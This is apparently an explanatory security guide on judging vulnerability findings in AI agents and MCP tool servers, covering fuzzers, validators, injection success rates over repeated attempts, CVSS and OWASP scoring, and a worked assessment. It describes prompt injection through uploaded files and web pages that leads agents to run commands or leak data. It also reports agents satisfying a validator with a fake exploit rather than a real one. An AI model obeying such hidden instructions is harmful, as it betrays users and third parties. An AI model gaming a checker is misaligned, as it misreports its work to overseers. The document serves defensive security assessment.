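The tests also assume that the first link holds, by giving the agent the hostile text as its user's request. This is realistic for a public chatbot, where any customer can type a prompt. An agent that finds the same text on a web page has more reason to ignore it, so the 106 results don't show that a hidden instruction would work.

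### Independent validators

A language model that judges its own attack can wrongly conclude that the attack worked. At the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, showed an agent that made a quoting mistake in its command, read the password file on its own machine, and mistook it for the target's.

Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, which builds AI agents to find security flaws. The company lets a model look for the attack but uses ordinary code to check the evidence. The simplest check uses a canary, a long random string placed somewhere an attacker should not be able to reach, such as a file outside the public folder or a row in a database. An agent that returns the string must have reached it, because guessing it is practically impossible.

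The same approach can test request forgery. XBOW puts a web server that holds a canary on the target's internal network and attacks the target from outside. Its agent used this setup to show that Apache Druid, a database system, could be made to fetch pages from internal addresses. Padilla's only evidence for request forgery in epwforge was a slow reply, and a canary would have shown whether the attack worked. But planting one requires the owner's cooperation, which an outsider scanning the internet doesn't have.

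If an agent claims to have found SQL injection, a validator can ask it for two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five. The validator then sends both requests itself and compares the response times.

Designing a validator means trading off false alarms against missed flaws. As proof that an agent can read any file on a server, a lenient validator accepts one request that returns the password file. A stricter one requires a script that returns whichever file the validator selects, so it rejects some real flaws that the agent couldn't turn into a reliable script.

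Agents also find ways to satisfy a validator without attacking anything. One validator for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside somebody else's web page, looked for a pop-up message. The agent submitted a link that contained the script itself, which the validator accepted because it did not check the type of link. Canaries are harder to cheat, but some home storage devices deliberately let users read every file, so an agent can retrieve the canary by using the product as intended. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that false positives of this kind remain, although the talk's title refers to zero false positives.

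With these checks in place, XBOW attacked web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, making 100 attempts per application for each type of flaw it tested. Dolan-Gavitt counted 174 reported vulnerabilities and about 650 not yet reported. Finding the maintainers and sending them the reports was the hardest part to automate.

### The 253 bugs found by ToFu

Ananto and colleagues also use ordinary code, rather than a language model, to decide whether a check has failed. ToFu, their fuzzer, sends a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and looks for problems. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a file tool can read a forbidden file without crashing. ToFu therefore uses each tool's description to work out what an input represents, such as a file path or a web address. A language model chooses suitable checks from a fixed set of 74 and drafts about 11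 starting inputs per tool. Ordinary code then varies the inputs and runs the checks.

The researchers tested 273 servers, whose code contained 3,405 tools, and found 508 candidate bugs. They reviewed these by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers. These bugs affect 343 tools, because several tools can share the same faulty code.

This is the primary study behind Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, a news report from October. The headline sounds worse than the breakdown:

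| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Hostile text repeated unescaped in the tool's output | 115 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 64 |
| Hostile text written into a log | 58 |
| Request forgery | 7 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

The first and third rows make up 68% of the total. Unescaped output is dangerous mainly if another program displays it as a web page, and a forged log entry harms only people who rely on the log. Access to files outside the intended folder is more often serious.

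The strength of the evidence also varies. For 326 of the 508 candidates, ToFu observed the dangerous operation or the unescaped text. For the other 182, it observed only that the tool accepted an input it should have rejected and reported success. A tool that accepts a forbidden path may have read the file or done nothing.

ToFu passes hostile values straight to the tools, so these tests involve no agent. Ananto and colleagues defend this by arguing that a tool should never trust its inputs just because they come from a model, so testers can establish separately how an attacker would deliver hostile values. In support, they describe an attack in which the model only has to repeat text formatted as a tool call, which the surrounding software then treats as a real call. They reproduced the attack in six agent frameworks, which shows that a model can pass on an attacker's exact values, but not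 how often a particular model would do so.

Their argument is convincing when applied to the tool's developer. Restricting a path to one folder usually takes little work, and nobody should wait for a working prompt injection before doing it. An operator with forty such reports also needs to know which flaws an attacker can reach in order to decide which to fix first.

The table shows how much of the chain each kind of evidence covers.

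| Evidence | Text arrives | Model makes the call | Value survives checks | Operation runs | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow alert | Untested | Untested | Only recognized checks considered | Untested | Untested |
| ToFu bug | Untested | Untested | Handler's checks tested | Sometimes observed | Sometimes observed |
| SCAN-MCP confirmed finding | Untested | Untested | Handler's checks tested | Observed | Observed |
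| VIPER-MCP's 106 vulnerabilities | Assumed | Observed | Observed | Observed | Observed |

### When an attack can't be reproduced

Many tests fail for reasons unrelated to security, so an unconfirmed finding may still be real. Ananto and colleagues began with 1,404 repositories that offered tools. They got at least one tool call to run in 417 of them and at least one to succeed in 273. The 1,131 repositories with no successful call may be as flawed as those 273.

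Missing credentials are a common obstacle to testing. ToFu ran all 123 tools of a server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, but only one ever returned success, and the others failed at login. ToFu reported no bugs in this server, while a language model that read the code flagged seven of its tools. Neither result can be checked without a working Sitecore account. Among servers that other scanners flagged and ToFu didn't, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before the tool's own logic ran.

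A test can also fail because its input is too mild to trigger the flaw. VIPER-MCP's data-flow stage found a request-forgery flaw in a server called directus-mcp, but its agent called the tool with a harmless public address and so did not confirm it. ToFu found the flaw by sending hostile addresses to the same server.

Testers need to interpret refusals carefully, because the model that refused may be their own attack writer rather than the target agent. Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on the 130 vulnerable servers, using five models as attack writers and the same five as target agents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, VIPER-MCP triggered a flaw in at most two servers, because the model refused to write them. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the target, it triggered flaws in 83. A team that used only Claude Haiku 4.5 to write attacks could have concluded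 that nearly all these servers were safe.

The choice of target model made much less difference. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, the program succeeded on 83 to 88 servers, whichever of the five models it attacked. The attacks arrived as the user's own requests, so this doesn't show that the models are equally easy to hijack with hidden text.

Chance also affects which bugs are found. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu three times with the same settings and the same model output, and it reported 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, of which only 342 appeared in all three runs. Of the 253 bugs in the main study, the researchers found 22 only by testing a tool for longer than the usual 60 seconds, in some cases for over an hour.

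A report should therefore record where an attempt stopped.

| What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The server didn't start, or the login failed | Nothing about the tool |
| The model writing the attack refused | Nothing about the server or the target agent |
| The hidden text never reached the target model | Nothing about the target model's resistance |
| The target model read the text and ignored it | This model resisted this wording in this run |
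| The handler rejected the hostile value | The handler stops this value |
| An attack that worked before a fix now fails in the same set-up | The fix stops this attack |

The last row is the strongest, because the earlier success shows that the test can detect the flaw. If there was no earlier success, a tester can first run the attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the server. If the attack fails there too, the test is probably broken.

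### Success over repeated attempts

Language models don't always respond in the same way, so an attack that fails today may work tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a single attempt will nearly always fail. But the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

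This calculation is often too pessimistic, because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that an attack always works in 2 of 100 test scenarios and never in the other 98. The average success rate is again 2%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario still have only a 2% chance of success. This case can't be distinguished from the previous one by the average alone.

The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface fall in between. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, and in some, all 200 attempts failed.

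The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success if the attacker learns from failures, as VIPER-MCP does. An attacker can target many agents at once instead of retrying one. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned web page and the attack works on 2% of them, it hijacks about 200.

Not all developers publish the figures needed to judge this. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

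OpenAI has since added injection results to its card for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, one of the model's three versions. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.94–3.77% of the time on average, depending on the version. At 3.77%, 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success, but these averages don't show whether attempts are independent.

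Such figures go out of date within months. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), again has a section on prompt injection in agents. A reviewer should use the card for the model the agent runs on and look for the result that matches how the agent works. For example, Opus 4.6's perfect score in a coding environment would be misleading for an agent that operates a desktop.

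In a large competition described by Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once. That is an average of about 21,000 attempts per model, so even a model that resisted 99.9% of them would have failed about 21 times. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

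Failed attacks can't prove that an agent is perfectly resistant. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts on Claude models in July 2026 succeeded, which would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 100 further attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

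Even this limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Willison (2026) made this point about 6,000 failed injection attempts, for which the same formula gives a maximum success rate of 0.05%. Willison accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent if prompt injection could make it cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

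## Risk: rating a finding and stating the evidence behind it

Willison's advice depends on two things, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it would do. Risk combines them, whereas severity is only how bad the harm would be if the attack worked. One way to combine them is to estimate the harm to expect in a year:

expected harm = n × p × h

Here n is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds (exploitability), and h is the average harm from a success. n depends largely on exposure, which determines who can try. Capability limits h.

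Suppose one flaw would let an attacker do $1 million of damage, but attackers try it only twice a year and succeed 0.1% of the time. The expected harm is $2,000 a year. Another flaw lets customers talk a public chatbot into a $100 refund. If 5,000 people a year try it and 2% succeed, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. The company might still fix the $1 million flaw first, because it can absorb a hundred refunds more easily than a sudden loss of $1 million.

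Reviewers rarely know n or p well enough to use the formula directly, so most ratings are words such as "high". A common mistake is to call an attack likely because its effects would be severe. A rating should therefore give severity and likelihood separately, and likelihood can be given as "unknown".

### Severity in CVSS 4.0

The standard severity score for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, owns it. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page on the US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes many of these scores, warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

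An assessor starts with the base score, which describes the worst case independently of any particular installation, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. The table applies the base questions to an online agent that summarizes files people upload.

| Base question | What it covers for this agent |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Whether the attacker can upload the file over a network |
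| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker has to get around a security measure |
| Attack requirements | Whether the attack needs special conditions in the deployment |
| Privileges required | Whether the attacker needs an account |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something, such as request a summary |
| Effects on the vulnerable system | The loss of secrecy, integrity or availability on the agent's own machine |
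| Effects on subsequent systems | The same losses on other systems that the agent can reach |

CVSS 4.0 introduced separate scoring of subsequent systems, which suits agents because their credentials often give access to systems far beyond the machine they run on. But CVSS has no metric for whether a model will follow a hidden instruction. An assessor can count the model's resistance as attack complexity, which can only be rated "low" or "high".

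Two further groups of questions adjust the base score. The threat group covers whether anyone has published or used an exploit, and the environmental group covers the particular installation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that the calculation assumes the most severe answers if an assessor leaves these questions blank. A score can therefore be high only because the assessor skipped them. The label CVSS-B marks a base score alone, while CVSS-BTE marks one that includes threat and environmental information.

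FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retired Report Confidence, a rating in earlier versions for how sure the assessor was that a flaw existed. This makes sense for published vulnerabilities, which somebody has usually checked, but it means assessors have no place to record that a scanner alert may be false.

CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks Exploit Prediction Scoring System EPSS*, a US government guide, describes EPSS, a separate score for likelihood. EPSS estimates the probability that somebody, anywhere in the world, will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It covers only flaws with CVE numbers. A flaw in a company's own agent normally has no CVE number and therefore no EPSS score.

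### OWASP's score for agents

The security nonprofit OWASP has built a scoring system for agents on top of CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March. The assessor starts with the CVSS base score C and adds part of the gap between C and 10:

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover how far the agent:

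- acts without human approval
- has powerful tools
- takes its instructions in natural language
- bases decisions on its surroundings
- behaves unpredictably
- hides its reasoning
- keeps memories
- changes identity
- works with other agents
- modifies itself.

T is 1 if attackers are using an exploit, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated one and 0.5 if none is known. M is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The defaults are 0.97 for T and 1 for M, so an assessor who keeps them assumes a demonstrated exploit and weak or absent safeguards.

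In OWASP's first example, an attacker gets an agent with code tools to infect a company's internal systems. The base score is 9.4 and F is 9, so the final score is 9.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 9.9. With no known exploit, it would fall only to 9.7. OWASP advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, so this drop makes no practical difference. Whether an exploit is known matters more when the base score is low. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals. The base score of 2.1 rises to 7.1 with the default multiplier, but would rise only to 4.7 with no known exploit.

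That base score of 2.1 is doubtful. OWASP marks the example as needing active user interaction because the attacker has to talk to the agent, but in CVSS "user interaction" means action by someone other than the attacker.

Unpredictable behavior always raises the score because, according to OWASP, it makes agents harder to control. But an attack is also less reliable if the model follows a hidden instruction only occasionally. The formula has no term for the attack's probability of success, which could offset the increase.

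The scores also bunch together at the top. Three of OWASP's ten examples are critical under CVSS, and seven are critical under the agent score. OWASP warns against averaging scores because a one-point difference doesn't always mean the same thing. The same objection applies to its own formula, which multiplies the points between C and 10 as if they were equal.

The ten factors may be more useful than the total. When they add a lot to a low base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the code flaw.

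### Scores from catalogue data

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, automate more of the rating. They ran three code scanners on 222 popular Python servers and assigned each finding to a category in the CWE catalogue of weaknesses. They then looked up that category's details there and in CAPEC, a companion catalogue of attack patterns. A category's risk is:

R = (LA × LE × MI) × (TS × CC)

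The first bracket is meant to represent likelihood. LA is the catalogued likelihood of an attack, LE is the likelihood of exploitation, and MI is the number of ways the weakness can enter software, such as during design or coding. The second bracket represents impact. TS is the typical severity and CC is the number of listed consequences. For a bypass that works by changing a record's identifier, the values are 3, 3, 1, 5 and 3, and their product is 135 before rescaling.

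MI doesn't belong in an attack's likelihood. A category with three listed origins scores three times as high as one with a single origin, even though once a flaw is in a server's code, it makes no difference to an attacker whether it got there during design or coding.

The CWE catalogue gives no likelihood of exploitation for 76.4% of its entries. When either this rating or CAPEC's likelihood of attack is missing, the researchers use the other in its place. The formula then multiplies one rating by itself, although the researchers present the two as separate conditions that a high score must meet.

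Kumar and colleagues score a whole server by combining its findings with a kind of average that gives extra weight to high-risk categories, then multiplying by the logarithm of the number of findings plus one. Oddly, adding minor findings can lower the score. A server with a single finding in the top category, rated 100, scores 30.1. If it also had 99 findings in a category rated 5, it would score 22.4, because the minor findings reduce the average by a larger factor than they increase the multiplier.

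The researchers found at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%) and placed 65.9% of those in the "high" or "very high" bands. The bands are relative because the researchers take the logarithm of each server's raw score and rescale the results so that the lowest server gets 0 and the highest gets 100. If every raw score fell by half, each server would stay in the same band, so the 65.9% is not evidence that most servers are dangerous.

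The evidence for the reported "exploit chains" is no stronger. Kumar and colleagues note that 87% of servers with weaknesses in their tools also have weaknesses in access control or communication. But missing authorization alone appeared in 154 of the 191 servers (81%), so a large overlap would be expected even if the weaknesses were unrelated. Nobody tested whether they can be combined in an attack.

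Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't reflect how exploitable a specific flaw is. The confused-deputy category, which they link to prompt injection, gets only 5 out of 100. They sent demonstration exploits to server owners with their reports, but didn't use the results in the scores. The method could help someone choose which of many servers to review first, but it can't show whether an attack on any of them works.

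### Scoring a hundred agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ; Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rates finished products instead of code. It scores 100 agents on ten kinds of attack surface, six factors that determine potential damage and five kinds of defense. The project comes from Adversa, which sells AI security services and so has a commercial interest in finding weak defenses.

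The researchers placed 40% of the agents in the group with a large attack surface and weak defenses, and only 11% in the group with a large attack surface and strong defenses. They report that 83% of the credit they gave for defenses has no public evidence behind it. This makes many of the placements uncertain, because a vendor may have exaggerated a defense or left a good one undocumented.

AIRQ doesn't test whether an attack works either. It reports that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, but this figure compares calculated scores, not successful attacks before and after sandboxing. It also reports that whether an agent runs tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage. A buyer could sensibly start by asking whether an agent runs tools, but part of the 76% may come from how AIRQ defines damage.

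The overall AIRQ score can mislead a buyer who wants the least risky agent. Powerful agents with matching defenses score well, while agents with limited power lose points even when their defenses are adequate. Removing an unnecessary tool could therefore make an agent safer but lower its score.

For any rating, Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring each agent twice, as the vendor ships it and as the customer has configured it, because the two scores can differ by more than the gap between classes of agent. They also advise against treating a lack of known flaws as evidence of safety, since well-studied agents tend to have more published flaws.

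### VEX statements

A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement can explain why a known flaw is harmless in a particular product, which a score cannot do. It is a short, machine-readable record, usually from the product's supplier, that names a product and a known vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

A supplier that chooses "not affected" should say why. The standard reasons are that:

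- the product doesn't contain the faulty component
- the component is there, but the faulty code isn't
- the faulty code never runs
- an attacker can't control what reaches it
- existing protections block the attack.

For example, an MCP server might include an image library with a flaw in its resizing code. If the server uses the library only to read a picture's dimensions, the supplier can state that the faulty code never runs, and customers can ignore scanner alerts about the flaw.

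The fourth reason needs particular care with agents, because a stranger's email can influence the inputs to a local server even when only the host can call it. A VEX statement is also only the supplier's claim, so a cautious customer will want to know what the supplier checked.

VEX applies to known vulnerabilities, typically those with CVE numbers, so a company can't use it to answer a new alert about its own code. Its reviewers can still borrow the four statuses and the practice of giving a reason.

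### Labelling and dating the evidence

*MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) proposes labels for the evidence behind a rating. Schipper runs MCP Observatory, a site that had catalogued 74,101 servers by September 6, 2026.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | A record that anyone can verify | 2,122 servers have a build attestation |
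| Reported | A claim by someone else, passed on unchecked | 18,946 servers have an entry or similar signal from the official registry |
| Inferred | A guess from a pattern, keyword or score | 17,852 servers have a total of 45,525 safety findings |

A build attestation is cryptographic evidence of a package's source and build process. It doesn't show that the package is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp, the email server that began copying its users' messages, could have attested the malicious version too.

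Inferred findings are by far the most common, but their number is a poor measure of danger. More than half of them (24,373 of 45,525) are instances of one code pattern with the lowest severity. The site's keyword search raised no permission flag on 82% of the servers whose tools it had captured, but a powerful tool might not use any of the keywords.

Some servers also look clean because nobody has read their code. Schipper's program had read the code of 66,212 servers, which left 7,889 unread. Of these, 1,944 would have received one of the two best grades, so the site shows "insufficient evidence" instead. Another 101 already had a worrying grade, which the site keeps as a minimum level of risk because reading the code could only make the grade worse.

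Grades go out of date quickly. The catalogue's servers together averaged 3,657 releases a day in the previous month, or about one per server every 20 days, although a few busy projects probably made many of them. The site listed 43,583 grades as current, 20,417 as stale and 8,010 as waiting for its analyzer. A reader who saw only the letter grade couldn't tell which of these groups it belonged to, so a rating should include its date and the version the reviewer examined.

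These labels were designed for a public catalogue. A company reviewing its own agent also needs a label for what it has tested.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a company's assistant has three tools. One reads shared files, one fetches web pages, and one, `run_report`, runs a script that produces a monthly sales report. A scanner flags `run_report` with the alert "critical: command execution".

The reviewer starts with the handler, which takes a month as text and inserts it, unchecked, into a shell command. The alert is therefore correct about the code, which has the same flaw as bytebot's file-writing tool. If the handler had accepted only a valid month, the reviewer could have closed the alert here.

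The company uses the same code in two places:

- On an analyst's laptop, the assistant runs in a container with a read-only copy of the sales files and no credentials. It can fetch pages only from the company's intranet, and the analyst approves each report.
- On a server, it runs every night with nobody watching. It summarizes files that suppliers upload and follows any links in them. Its account can also read and change customer records stored on that server.

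| Question | Laptop | Overnight service |
|---|---|---|
| What can `run_report` do? | Run any command inside the container | Run any command that the account allows, including changing customer records |
| What can the tools do together? | Combine sales files with intranet text, but not send anything outside the company | Read one supplier's prices and send them to another in a web address |
| Who can call the tool directly? | Only the host | Only the host |
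| Who can influence it? | The analyst, the sales team and anyone who can edit the intranet | Any supplier, and the owner of any linked page |
| Which boundary could someone cross? | An employee who may only edit the intranet could falsify a report | A supplier who may only upload files could control customer records |
| Is there any sign of malice? | No, it looks like a careless mistake | No, the code is the same |

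The second row shows a problem that the alert did not cover. In the overnight service, a hidden instruction could get the agent to leak a supplier's prices using only the file and web tools, so fixing `run_report` would not prevent this.

Next, the reviewer tests the handler in an isolated copy by calling it directly with a harmless value that creates an empty file if the shell runs it. If the file appears, the test confirms the flaw in the handler, but the model's part remains untested.

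The reviewer therefore hides a request with the same harmless value in 20 test files and has a copy of the overnight service summarize them. If the copy never makes the requested call, that is encouraging but weak evidence, because an attack that worked 5% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about 36% of such tests. At that rate, a supplier who uploaded one hostile file a night would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once within 30 nights, if the attempts were independent.

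The overnight service gets a CVSS severity score of 8.7, assuming that the attacker needs a supplier account but no help from a user, and that success would give full control of the server. The laptop gets about 5.3 if the reviewer lowers the impact rating to a limited loss of integrity. That score does not yet account for the approval step. The scanner's "critical" label would be too high for both.

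OWASP's formula gives the overnight service a different rating. Suppose the ten factors add up to 5, with full marks for autonomy, tools, natural-language control and unpredictability, and half marks for use of context and opacity. The score is then 9.0 with no known exploit, or 9.3 if the handler test counts as a demonstration. Both are "critical", although no attack through the agent has worked. The reviewer can report the CVSS severity and state the likelihood separately:

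> **Laptop, version 4.2, reviewed December 4, 2026.** An employee with permission to edit the intranet might be able to run commands in the analyst's container and falsify a sales report. The severity is medium (CVSS 5.3). The likelihood is unknown; the model would have to follow a hidden instruction and the analyst would have to approve the call. In testing, the handler ran a command inserted into the month. Judging from its settings, the container has no credentials and can reach only the intranet. Hidden instructions on intranet pages were not tested. The recommended action is to install the corrected handler in the next regular update.

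> We reviewed version 4.2 of the overnight service on December 4, 2026. A supplier with permission only to upload files might be able to run commands on the server and read or change customer records. The severity is high (CVSS 8.7), but the likelihood is unknown. In our tests, 20 hidden instructions failed, which doesn't rule out a success rate of up to about 15%. We also tested the handler and found that it runs a command inserted into the month value. The server team reported that nothing filters outgoing traffic. We did not read the library that opens uploaded spreadsheets. We recommend fixing this problem now and reviewing it again if the model, tools, permissions or code change. In a related finding, the agent might leak one supplier's prices to another.

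The company should immediately change the handler to accept only a valid month and start the script without a shell. The change is small and removes nothing users need, so there is no reason to wait for a successful attack. The reviewer should then repeat the handler test, which should now fail.

Until the corrected version is running, the overnight service can operate without `run_report` as a tool. The scheduling program already has the month and can run the report without input from the model.

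The overnight service should also have less access, whatever happens to the handler. Its account should have read-only access, limited to the records that the report uses. The agent should stop following links in suppliers' files and should handle each supplier's files in a separate session with no access to the others. These changes would protect the suppliers' prices even if the model followed a hidden instruction in the future. More injection tests would help the company estimate the likelihood of an attack, but they can wait until it has made these changes.
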